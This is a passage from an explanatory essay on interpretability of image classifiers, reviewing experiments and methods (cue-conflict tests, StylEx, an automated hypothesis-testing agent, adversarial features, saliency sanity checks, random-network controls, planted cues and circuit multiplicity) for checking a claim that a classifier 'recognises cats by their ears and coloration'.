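Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one kind of information at a time from 800 ordinary pictures in 16 categories. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid also disrupted local shape, since the smaller pieces break up parts such as ears. A filter that smooths fine detail but mostly preserves edges reduced texture, and converting the picture to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people did the same task as the networks. The table shows the share of their original accuracy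 that people and networks kept:

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

By this measure, the older ResNet-50 depends mainly on local shape, which would fit a claim about ears better than the result of the elephant experiment did. So does a ResNet-50 that Burgert and colleagues adapted to Oxford-IIIT Pet, a collection of cat and dog photographs. But networks for medical images depended more on colour, and those for satellite pictures more on texture.

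However, shuffling 36 pieces may simply do more damage than smoothing the fur. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the edits on a common scale. They described each picture with a fixed set of measurements that don't come from any of the tested networks, then calculated how well these separated the categories:

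```
J   = scatter between categories / scatter within categories
SDI = 1 - (J for edited pictures / J for original pictures)
```

If J falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) is 0.25, whichever edit caused the fall. Jiang and colleagues compared blurring, which removes texture, with warping, which distorts shape, at similar SDI values. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, so the conclusion was again that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

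This result is weaker than it looks, because Jiang and colleagues changed the edits as well as the scale. They replaced shuffling with warping, which doesn't create artificial edges between pieces, and used an ordinary blur where Burgert and colleagues had mainly used an edge-preserving filter. At typical settings, the blur reduced one of their two measures of shape to 57% of its original value, while warping left both measures of texture above 80%. Some of the damage they attribute to lost texture may therefore come from lost shape. The SDI also depends on the chosen measurements, which may miss information the networks use.

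*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found problems with the scoring of the original experiment. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape preference score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. Restricting the answers to a few classes can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", it appears to recognise the cat once "rabbit" is removed from the list. When Kim and colleagues allowed every class as an answer, convolutional networks identified only 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures in the original pictures.

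They built a new test with clearer pictures that each show either a shape or a texture. A network's score is 1 divided by the rank of the right class among all its answers, so second place scores 1/2. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one. But the new test uses different classes for the two properties, such as clocks and hourglasses for shape, and strawberries and brain coral for texture. A network could get a balanced score by using shape for clocks and texture for strawberries, so the score doesn't show which it uses for cats.

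None of these experiments settles the claim about coloration. In the elephant experiment, a cat's stripes and colours would both count as texture, so the results can't separate them. Greyscale tests do isolate colour, and they consistently show that it matters least for most networks trained on everyday photographs. Jiang and colleagues found that removing colour did less damage than typical amounts of blurring or warping in all ten networks they tested. But a tabby in greyscale still has its stripes, and a filter that preserves edges may also leave bold stripes intact.

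Averages over many classes can also hide different results for animals with distinctive coats. Burgert and colleagues found that zebras were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape. To find out whether a classifier uses a tabby's coat, a researcher would have to edit the stripes and the colour separately, as in the invented example.

### Letting a generator find the attributes

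All these tests require someone to choose the changes beforehand. *Explaining in Style* introduced StylEx, a system that searches for the changes itself. It uses a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to make pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The generator has thousands of internal settings, some of which control recognisable properties such as how far a mouth is open.

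An ordinary generator may fail to reproduce details that matter to a classifier. StylEx therefore includes the classifier in the generator's training. An encoder turns a real photograph into settings, and the generator rebuilds the photograph from these settings and the classifier's output for the original. Training penalises differences between the original and rebuilt pictures, and between the classifier's outputs for the two. If the classifier uses the shape of the pupils, the generator has to learn to reproduce that shape.

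The system then changes one setting at a time, up and down, in many photographs. It picks the setting that raises the score for the other class most on average, removes the photographs in which this change had a large effect, and repeats the search with the rest. This keeps one property that matters for most animals from dominating the list.

For a classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs with at least 95% accuracy, the main attributes included open or closed mouths, the shape of the eyes, and pointed or dropped ears. This is close to direct evidence for half of the sentence about cats, but the classifier only decides between cats and dogs. Coats may matter less for that decision than for telling cats from all other objects, since dogs have fur too.

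In a user study, people watched animations of pictures changing, then picked which of two new animations showed the same attribute. They were right 93.3% of the time for cats and dogs, compared with 65% for attributes found by an earlier method. People could therefore recognise the attributes and tell them apart. They did not have to predict the classifier's answers, so the study didn't test whether the attributes gave them a good understanding of the classifier.

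A separate test measured how much of the decision the attributes covered. Changing up to ten of them reversed the classifier's answer for only 25% of the cat and dog photographs, and it took 40 to reverse 94%. The paper attributes this to the large visual differences between cats and dogs. For a classifier of healthy and diseased leaves, ten were enough for 91.2%. A short description of the cat and dog classifier that mentions only pointed ears can therefore be correct but omit most of what would have to change to reverse the answer.

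StylEx provides evidence that the classifier uses folded ears, which might be a sensible rule or an accident of the training data. It is easy to mistake this for evidence about cats themselves. Wevolver's *Interactive StylEx system aims to unveil how a classifier operates* quotes two Google engineers, Oran Lang and Inbar Mosseri, who suggested that users could conclude that "cats' ears do not tend to be folded". That conclusion is about cats, or about the photographs, rather than the classifier.

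Google's researchers later applied the approach to medicine. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* describes tests on eye photographs and chest X-rays. These included established tasks where doctors already knew some of the relevant signs, which provided a check that wasn't available for the cat and dog classifier.

Most newer systems use diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise in many small steps. According to *FiRe* (2026), a method called DiME first used the classifier to guide these steps towards another class. It produced realistic pictures, but slowly, and a faster successor relied on approximations that could make the guidance unstable. Several methods from 2026 address these weaknesses:

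- Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, confine the changes to the regions that matter to the decision, and report a more than thirtyfold increase in speed over their baseline.
- Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, let users switch named concepts on and off. They build the classifier into the generator, so the method doesn't directly explain a classifier that somebody has already trained.
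- Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, replace diffusion with a related technique called flow matching, which needs less computation, and steer the picture directly towards a chosen class.

Researchers compare these methods mainly by how realistic the edited pictures are and how often the edits change the classifier's answer. Neither measure guarantees a useful explanation, because a realistic edit that turns a cat into a dog may change the ears, muzzle and eyes together, so nobody can tell which change mattered. StylEx mostly avoids this problem by changing one setting at a time, but a single setting can still alter several features that usually occur together.

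### An agent that revises its own claims

An AI agent can carry out the whole process, from proposing an explanation to making the pictures that test it. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes one called SAIA, built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that can also read pictures. SAIA can look up the photographs that score highest for a class, generate new pictures, edit existing ones and run the classifier on the results.

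The agent starts by proposing several attributes and testing them. In one example, it concluded that a classifier gave higher scores to teddy bears in educational settings. A separate copy of the language model then described ten pictures that should score high if this was true and ten that should score low, and an image generator drew them. The scores didn't fit the conclusion, and the highest-scoring pictures showed children playing with the bears, so the agent based its next hypothesis on this. The process stops when the two groups of scores are far enough apart or after ten rounds, and it usually takes two to four rounds.

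Li and colleagues built 130 classifiers with known dependencies, of 18 kinds, to test whether the agent could identify them correctly. Each classifier combines an existing object detector with a second model that checks for a condition the researchers chose. In a bird classifier that depends on beaches, the detector first looks for a bird. If it finds one but the second model finds no beach, the classifier lowers the score.

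SAIA's descriptions predicted the classifiers' scores better with each round of revision, on average, and better than descriptions from three simpler methods. The advantage was moderate. When GPT-4 judged which description better matched a strong planted dependency, it chose SAIA's over the other methods' about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. SAIA did worse on planted dependencies that contradicted common associations, probably because the expectations of its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, influenced which hypotheses it tried. Current models would probably do better, but their expectations could still influence which hypotheses they try.

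The results most relevant to the claim about cats come from ten extra classifiers, each with two planted dependencies. Five required both attributes, such as a bench that was wooden and on a beach, and the agent found both in 80% of these cases. The other five accepted either attribute, and the agent found both in only 20%. Li and colleagues think it tended to stop once it had found one. A cat classifier that can use either ears or coat would pose the same problem, and so would the sofa in the invented classifier.

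The planted dependencies are also simpler than those in trained networks. Each is a separate program attached to a detector, with a condition that can be stated in a few words. Success shows that the agent can find such conditions, but a real cat classifier may combine hundreds of influences that have no names.

The agent found plausible dependencies in real models. It reported that CLIP recognises teachers partly by classroom backgrounds, and that YOLOv8, which locates objects in pictures, scores pedestrians higher at crossings. In both cases, the scores for newly generated pictures changed as predicted. But pictures of a teacher in a classroom and of a teacher on a beach may also differ in clothing, posture and lighting, so editing only the background of one picture would be a stricter test.

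### Patterns people cannot see

Editing a picture tests only the properties selected by a person or program. Classifiers also respond to changes that people can't see. Suppose a very simple classifier multiplies each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224-by-224 colour picture by a weight of 0.002 or -0.002 and adds the results to get a score. Changing every number by 0.004, about one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, is practically invisible. If each change has the same sign as its weight, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.002 × 0.004, or about 1.2. Pictures altered in this way to cause mistakes are called adversarial examples.

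Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks respond to these faint patterns because the patterns help to predict the class. The patterns are "non-robust", meaning that a small change to the picture can remove or reverse them. Many researchers had regarded the mistakes that such changes cause as defects in the networks.

Striking evidence came from training networks on adversarial examples. In a version with cats and dogs, a researcher would alter each dog photograph slightly until a network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat", and do the reverse with the cat photographs. To a person, every label would look wrong. If a second network trained on these pictures learned from visible features such as ears, it would call real cats dogs. In the actual experiments, networks trained on such pictures did well on ordinary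 photographs with correct labels, so they must have learned from the faint patterns introduced by the alterations.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) summarises a second result, in which Ilyas and colleagues removed the non-robust patterns from the training pictures. Networks trained on the edited pictures were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs, so the patterns had been helping networks classify those photographs correctly. Networks trained on similar data can learn the same patterns, which helps explain why a picture altered to fool one network often fools another.

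Later work complicates this account. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of the patterns are closely tied to visible features and look meaningless only when isolated. Others are artefacts of the dataset, unrelated to the visible object. In cat pictures, the first kind might include fine details of fur, and the second might include traces of how people photographed or stored the pictures. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that the patterns are real features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that exploit predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. An adversarial example is therefore not enough to show that a classifier normally relies on a hidden pattern. The training experiments are better evidence for that.

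Because of such patterns, a statement about ears could be true but explain only a small part of the classifier's decision. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph 2.0 points for ears, 1.0 for stripes and 7.0 for faint patterns, then subtracts 3.0, for a score of 7.0. Covering the ears lowers the score to 5.0, removing the stripes lowers it to 6.0, and covering other parts of the picture hardly changes it. These edits all seem to support the claim about ears and coloration, but those two features supply only 3.0 of the 10.0 points added. If someone added the same faint patterns to a picture of an empty sofa, the classifier would score it 4.0 and call it a cat.

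Faint patterns can also distort the tests. Blurring removes fine detail, so a network may fail on blurred pictures because they have lost patterns that nobody would describe as fur texture. An image generator that folds a cat's ears may redraw the whole photograph and erase some of the faint patterns throughout it. A researcher can check for this by having the generator rebuild the photograph without folding the ears. If the cat score falls by 1.5 after rebuilding alone and by 1.6 with the ears folded, almost none of the drop comes from the ears.

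## Checking an explanation when the right answer is unknown

Any of these methods can mislead, so two careful researchers may explain the same classifier differently. Rumbelow imagined a case in which one method indicates that a cat classifier uses ears and whiskers, and another indicates that it uses eyes and tails. Both explanations are easy to read, but nobody has an answer key that shows which is closer to what the classifier does.

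The formula in the invented classifier's last layer would settle the dispute, because it has terms for ears and whiskers but none for eyes or tails. A real classifier also has a formula, but its terms have no descriptions, so researchers need methods like these two to find out what the terms stand for.

### Why looking sensible is not enough

Researchers have often judged explanations by whether they look sensible. Rumbelow called this "a terrible idea", while admitting to being a bit dramatic. The person judging knows a lot about cats and little about the classifier, so they mostly check the explanation against what they know about cats. Ears, whiskers, eyes and tails are all parts of a cat, so both explanations look sensible.

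Suppose a viewer finds 90% of correct explanations sensible, but also 85% of incorrect ones, because most incorrect explanations also name parts of a cat. If an explanation initially had a 50% chance of being correct, the viewer's approval raises that chance to only 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.85), or 51.4%. The viewer may also reject a correct explanation because it mentions sofas instead of parts of a cat.

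In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues compared heat maps for an image classifier with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks the outlines in a picture. Some methods produced heat maps that looked strikingly similar to the outlines. The edge detector also highlighted parts of the picture that seemed relevant to the classifier's answer, although it did not use the classifier.

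### Running the method on an untrained network

Adebayo and colleagues therefore tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They made a heat map for a trained network, replaced the network's weights with random ones, and made the map again. An untrained network can't have learned to use ears, so if the second map still highlights the ears as before, the first map is not evidence that the trained network uses them. They also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the wrong labels but could only guess on new pictures.

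Maps of plain slopes, which measure how much the score changes with each pixel, changed a great deal, and so did Grad-CAM maps. Guided backpropagation, which also sets negative slopes to zero on the way back through each ReLU, produced nearly the same map as before. (An early version of the paper described guided backpropagation as completely unaffected by random weights, which an erratum in the project's code repository, *sanity checks saliency*, corrects.)

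Another group of methods multiplies each slope by the brightness of the pixel. An invented row of five pixels shows the problem with this:

```
pixels                     0     0     1     1     0
slopes, trained network   0.3  -0.2   0.5  -0.4   0.1
product                    0     0    0.5  -0.4    0
slopes, random network   -0.6   0.1  -0.3   0.7   0.2
product                    0     0   -0.3   0.7    0
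```

Both products are nonzero only at the third and fourth pixels because all the others are black. The signs differ, but a viewer who looks only at which pixels light up sees the same shape. In the real experiments, the outline of a bird was still visible in such maps after Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers. When they took the signs into account, the maps had almost no similarity to the originals as soon as the top layers were randomised.

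Some of the failures may have come from the choice of pictures. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a correct map should highlight it for a trained network and may reasonably do so for a random one too. They combined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes. Guided backpropagation now highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one, so it passed the check.

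This supports testing heat maps for a cat classifier on photographs that contain other prominent objects. Yona and Greenfeld agreed that a useful map has to depend on the network, but concluded that the test may be too weak to choose between methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new image classifier and found that random weights greatly changed the heat maps. The paper says this suggests that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong, because a method that highlighted an arbitrary region for each set of weights would also pass.

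### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for matches that occur by chance.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, collected similar results from neural networks and added another. They gave the language model BERT random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. A probe could still use the activations to predict better than chance whether a review was positive, because random weights scramble the input without destroying all the information in it.

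Their remedy is to apply the same method to many random networks of the same design and calculate

```
p = (1 + random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + random networks)
```

Suppose a probe detects ears with 90% accuracy in a trained classifier and with 78% to 84% accuracy in 20 random copies. None of the copies does as well, so p = 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The effect size is more informative, as it shrinks from 40 points above guessing to 6 points above the best random copy.

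Méloux and colleagues applied this test to the trained BERT. Every layer predicted the tone of a review much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers passed the test.

Twenty random networks are too few for a search through many units. At a threshold of 0.05, a researcher who tests 100 unrelated units should expect about five to pass by chance. A simple correction divides the threshold by 100, to 0.0005, and the p-value can't be that low with fewer than 1,999 random networks.

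Sparse autoencoders need similar controls. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that several common scores for dictionaries did not always clearly separate trained networks from random ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) left the network unchanged and fixed either the dictionary's directions or its activation patterns at random. These partly random dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the network's behaviour, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. A high score for an entry described as "cat ears" is therefore weak evidence until a researcher has scored random dictionaries in the same way.

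Méloux and colleagues call passing their test "a very low bar". The test can show that a result depends on training, as Ahmed did for Claude's answers by shuffling weights, but both of Rumbelow's methods might pass it.

### Planting the answer

Researchers can also test a method on a network they already understand. Rumbelow gave the example of a "network" that only adds up the brightness of an image's pixels. Each pixel contributes its own brightness to the total, so the correct heat map is the picture itself. Wherever a method's heat map differs from the picture, the method is wrong.

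Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, brought this idea closer to real classifiers. They took photographs of two bird species and assigned each photograph one of two new labels at random, with equal odds. A classifier that used only the birds would be right half the time. They then altered part of every photograph in one of the new classes, for example by blurring it or adding a watermark. Any classifier with high accuracy therefore had to be using the alteration.

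The coin toss matters because a network may not use a planted cue. An earlier test by other researchers used pictures in which dogs and birds had different backgrounds, and it treated a heat map as correct if it highlighted only the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those pictures could also do well from the animals alone.

The researchers trained 100 classifiers, of which 70 were right more than 95% of the time. For these 70, nearly all of a correct heat map should have fallen inside the altered area. None of the five methods tested achieved this consistently. The best was SHAP, which estimates how much each part of a picture adds to the prediction. When the altered area covered 40% of the picture, SHAP placed 69% of its map inside it, compared with the 40% expected from a random map.

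The methods often detected a watermark more easily than its absence, although a classifier can use either. As a classifier's accuracy rose during training, it also relied more on the alteration, but most methods failed to show this increase.

In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues let the birds carry some information too, by keeping more than half of the original labels. There is then no single correct map, but there is a range of defensible ones. Suppose 80% of the labels are original and a classifier is always right. It could be right at most 80% of the time from the birds alone, but 100% of the time from the alteration alone, and 50% from neither. A standard measure called the Shapley value averages what each source adds on its own and what it adds after the other:

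```
alteration:  ((1.0 - 0.5) + (1.0 - 0.8)) / 2 = 0.35
birds:       ((0.8 - 0.5) + (1.0 - 1.0)) / 2 = 0.15
```

The alteration should therefore get at least 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15), or 70%, of the credit. Many of the heat maps gave it less.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" of this kind before using a method on a real classifier. For Rumbelow's case, a researcher could shuffle the labels on photographs of cats and dogs, paint a green collar on every animal now labelled "cat", and train a classifier. If a method produces an explanation based on ears and whiskers, the explanation probably reflects what cats look like rather than what this classifier uses.

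Passing the dry run would be encouraging, but the method might still fail on an ordinary classifier. The collar is a single strong cue in a known place, while a real classifier may combine hundreds of weak ones. SAIA, the agent that revises its own explanations, usually found only one of two planted cues when either alone was enough. Korznikov and colleagues planted many features at once in artificial data. Three of the four kinds of sparse autoencoder they tested recovered only 7–9% of the features, despite explaining about 71% of the variation in the activations. A researcher who saw only the 71% figure could easily have thought that the autoencoders had worked well.

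A commenter on Rumbelow's post argued that to check the statement "this unit represents a car" against a true standard, a researcher would need an exact account of what a car is. Tests on small mathematical networks work well because researchers can exactly define everything involved. Zhou and colleagues could likewise list the pixels of a watermark, but nobody has a definition of an ear exact enough to settle whether drawn ears, a fox's ears and ears hidden under fur all count.

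A planted watermark does avoid the hardest part of the problem, as the reply says. For many purposes, though, a researcher can use a list of test pictures instead of a definition of "ear" and report the result for each picture. People can rely on those results even though the meaning of "ear" remains unsettled.

### Predicting results before looking

The two explanations in Rumbelow's case make different predictions about some photographs. If each pair of features is essential to the decision, they predict:

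| New picture | Ears and whiskers | Eyes and tail |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph of a whole cat | Cat | Cat |
| Face of a sleeping cat, tail out of frame | Cat | Not a cat |
| Whole cat, with ears and whiskers edited out | Not a cat | Cat |
| Empty sofa | Not a cat | Not a cat |

Pictures like those in the first and last rows don't help the researcher choose between the explanations, no matter how many the researcher tries. Most ordinary photographs are of this kind, so both methods could seem to work. The middle rows are useful because they separate features that normally occur together.

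Researchers should write down their predictions before they run the classifier, because it's easy to change an explanation afterwards to fit the results. "It uses ears and whiskers" can become "it uses ears and whiskers unless the eyes are very clear" as soon as a picture contradicts it. With written predictions, researchers can also calculate how often guessing would do as well. With an even chance on each of ten pictures, a guesser would get at least nine right only about 1% of the time.

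*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that researchers should study how networks change during training, recommends a similar standard. An explanation should predict behaviour on new kinds of data in which the supposed mechanism still works but competing shortcuts don't. It should also predict when the network will fail and which interventions would change its behaviour.

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe how CLIP may classify an apple as a phone if someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on it. A heat map that highlights the label doesn't explain why it affects the classification more than the fruit does. Researchers found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to explain and lets people anticipate similar ones. The evidence would have been stronger if someone had found the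 neurons first and used them to predict the mistake.

Correct predictions about new inputs don't show that an explanation has the causes right. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers on artificial tasks. In each task, more than one rule fit the training data perfectly, but the rules gave different answers on unfamiliar data. Patterns in the networks' attention on familiar data predicted which rule each network would follow. Yet when the researchers removed the parts of the networks that produced these patterns, the results showed that some of the patterns had hindered the rule they predicted.

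Predicting the effect of editing a weight can reveal such mistakes. In the invented classifier, someone who knows the weight and activation of E can predict that halving the weight will lower the example photograph's cat score from 1.3 to 0.3, while someone who knows only that "it uses ears" can predict just that the score will fall, which is easier to get right by luck. Olah's experiment with right-facing dogs' heads tested a prediction of the vaguer kind, about which animals the network would get wrong but not how many.

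### When several explanations pass

Two different explanations can also pass the same tests. The best-known demonstration uses a tiny network that computes XOR, a function of two inputs that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. There are several ways to compute it, including these two:

| A | B | A or B | A and B | First column but not second | Only A | Only B | Only A or only B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
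| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The methods always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps, so looking inside the network might show which one it uses.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained such a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to describe each neuron in a circuit as a simple logical step, and found about 536 valid interpretations per circuit on average.

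A single neuron can have more than one valid interpretation because someone has to decide which activations count as 1. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, A and B, and its activation is 0 when both are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1.0 when both are 1. The neuron computes "A or B" if any activation above 0.25 counts as 1, but "A and B" if only activations above 0.75 count.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two methods of computing XOR and searching for parts of the network that matched the intermediate steps. They counted a match only when swapping those parts' activations between inputs changed the network's answer exactly as the proposed steps predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each method. Passing this demanding causal test therefore did not show which method the network used.

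As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when a network had to learn several functions at once, but going beyond about four functions didn't reduce it further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

XOR has only four basic inputs, so a wrong explanation of these networks has few chances to fail. A cat classifier can be tested on far more inputs, and a classifier with many classes has to learn many things at once. But real classifiers are also vastly larger, which allows more possible explanations, and the extra tests may not always outnumber them.

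A counting argument shows why a large network is likely to contain different sets of parts that give almost the same result. Suppose a score is the sum of 30 positive contributions that add up to 100. There are more than a billion (2^30) ways to keep some and leave out the rest, and every total lies between 0 and 100, so at least two of these selections must have totals within 0.0000001 of each other. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses a related argument to prove that circuits with little in common can reproduce a language model's behaviour on the same task, as long as the model favours one answer by a large enough margin.

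*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of certain groups of neurons in pre-trained language models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. If image classifiers behave similarly, explanations of how they recognise blurry or half-hidden cats need the most caution.

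Researchers disagree about whether circuits that look different really are different. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that they may carry out the same computation, in which case finding several is mostly harmless. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in how to analyse a model and found that the resulting circuits could not be substituted for one another.

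### Choosing between explanations that pass

One response is to accept any explanation that lets researchers predict and control the network well enough for its purpose. In the dead-salmon paper, Méloux and colleagues develop this into a procedure. Researchers first state which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. Which explanation does best is then a matter of fact, although explanations may still tie.

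"Ears and whiskers" and "eyes and tail" may be equally good explanations for someone sorting ordinary pet photographs, but not for someone who needs to know how the network classifies cats with folded ears. Judging an explanation by its purpose suits most people's reasons for wanting one, but they have to state that purpose beforehand. An explanation that passes for one purpose may fail for another, as happened with the transformers that had misleading attention patterns.

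Another response is to add criteria for judging explanations. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) start from a real version of Rumbelow's case, in which two groups studied the same network and published contradictory explanations. They recommend preferring explanations that are simple, cover many cases with the same few ideas, and succeed on data nobody had when the explanations were proposed. A good explanation should also be hard to vary. To test this, they score an explanation by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data, minus its complexity, and check whether any small change would raise the score.

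Suppose "it uses ears" takes 30 bits to state and gives the classifier's answers on a set of photographs a probability of 2^-20. Its score is -20 - 30 = -50. Adding an exception for one photograph that doesn't fit improves the fit by 2 bits but takes 12 bits to state, so the score falls to -60. Adding "or a tabby coat" instead improves the fit by 15 bits and takes 6 bits to state, so the score rises to -41. The explanation should therefore include the coat and leave out the exception, which is ad hoc.

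Simplicity is hard to measure. Explanations can rank differently depending on whether we count their units, the length of their description or the length of the shortest program that produces that description. In the XOR experiments, simplicity did not single out one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues doubted that one extra neuron was a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

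Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour compact proofs, a method that uses an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. Running the network on every possible input would prove this trivially. A good explanation allows a much shorter proof with nearly as strong a guarantee, so the explanation's accuracy and simplicity both count. Nobody yet knows how to do this usefully for large networks.

In the companion paper *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) reject the idea that an explanation can be judged only by its usefulness. They hold that a network's internal steps contain one ideal explanation of its behaviour, and that a faithful explanation must match those steps layer by layer as well as produce the same answers. This would rule out many explanations that only get the answers right. But the perfect matches in the XOR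 network also agreed with its internal activations, so their proposal needs a stricter standard of matching than current tests provide.

Méloux and colleagues suggest one such standard, accounting for the neurons an explanation leaves out. This may also be the best way to approach Rumbelow's two methods, because a real classifier, like the invented one, may have more than one set of features that is enough for the cat decision. If ears and whiskers are one such set and eyes and tail are another, each method's explanation is correct but incomplete.

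### Questions to ask about the sentence

Someone who reads "It recognises cats by their ears and coloration" can ask one question about each of the five claims. The table uses ears as its example, and the reader needs to answer the first four questions separately for coloration.

| Claim | Question | Evidence that would answer it | What people often offer instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A unit carries the information | Can a probe find the ears better than in untrained networks? | Accuracy on new photographs, compared with many random copies of the network | A probe that does better than guessing |
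| 2. The unit responds to ears | Does it respond to ears without the rest of a cat, and not to similar shapes? | Pictures from its whole range of activation, plus edited ones that separate ears from fur and triangles | The photographs that activate it most |
| 3. The weights fit the description | Which earlier units raise or lower its activation, and in which positions? | A trace of positive and negative weights, with a correct prediction about an edited weight | A diagram of the strongest connections for one picture |
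| 4. The cat score depends on the unit | How much does the score change when only this unit changes, and when likely backups change too? | Realistic replacement values, with the effect of changing other units for comparison | A heat map that highlights the ears |
| 5. Ears and coloration carry most of the decision | How much of the score do they explain, and for which pictures? | A measured share, and written predictions for pictures where ears and coat conflict with other cues | A few convincing examples |
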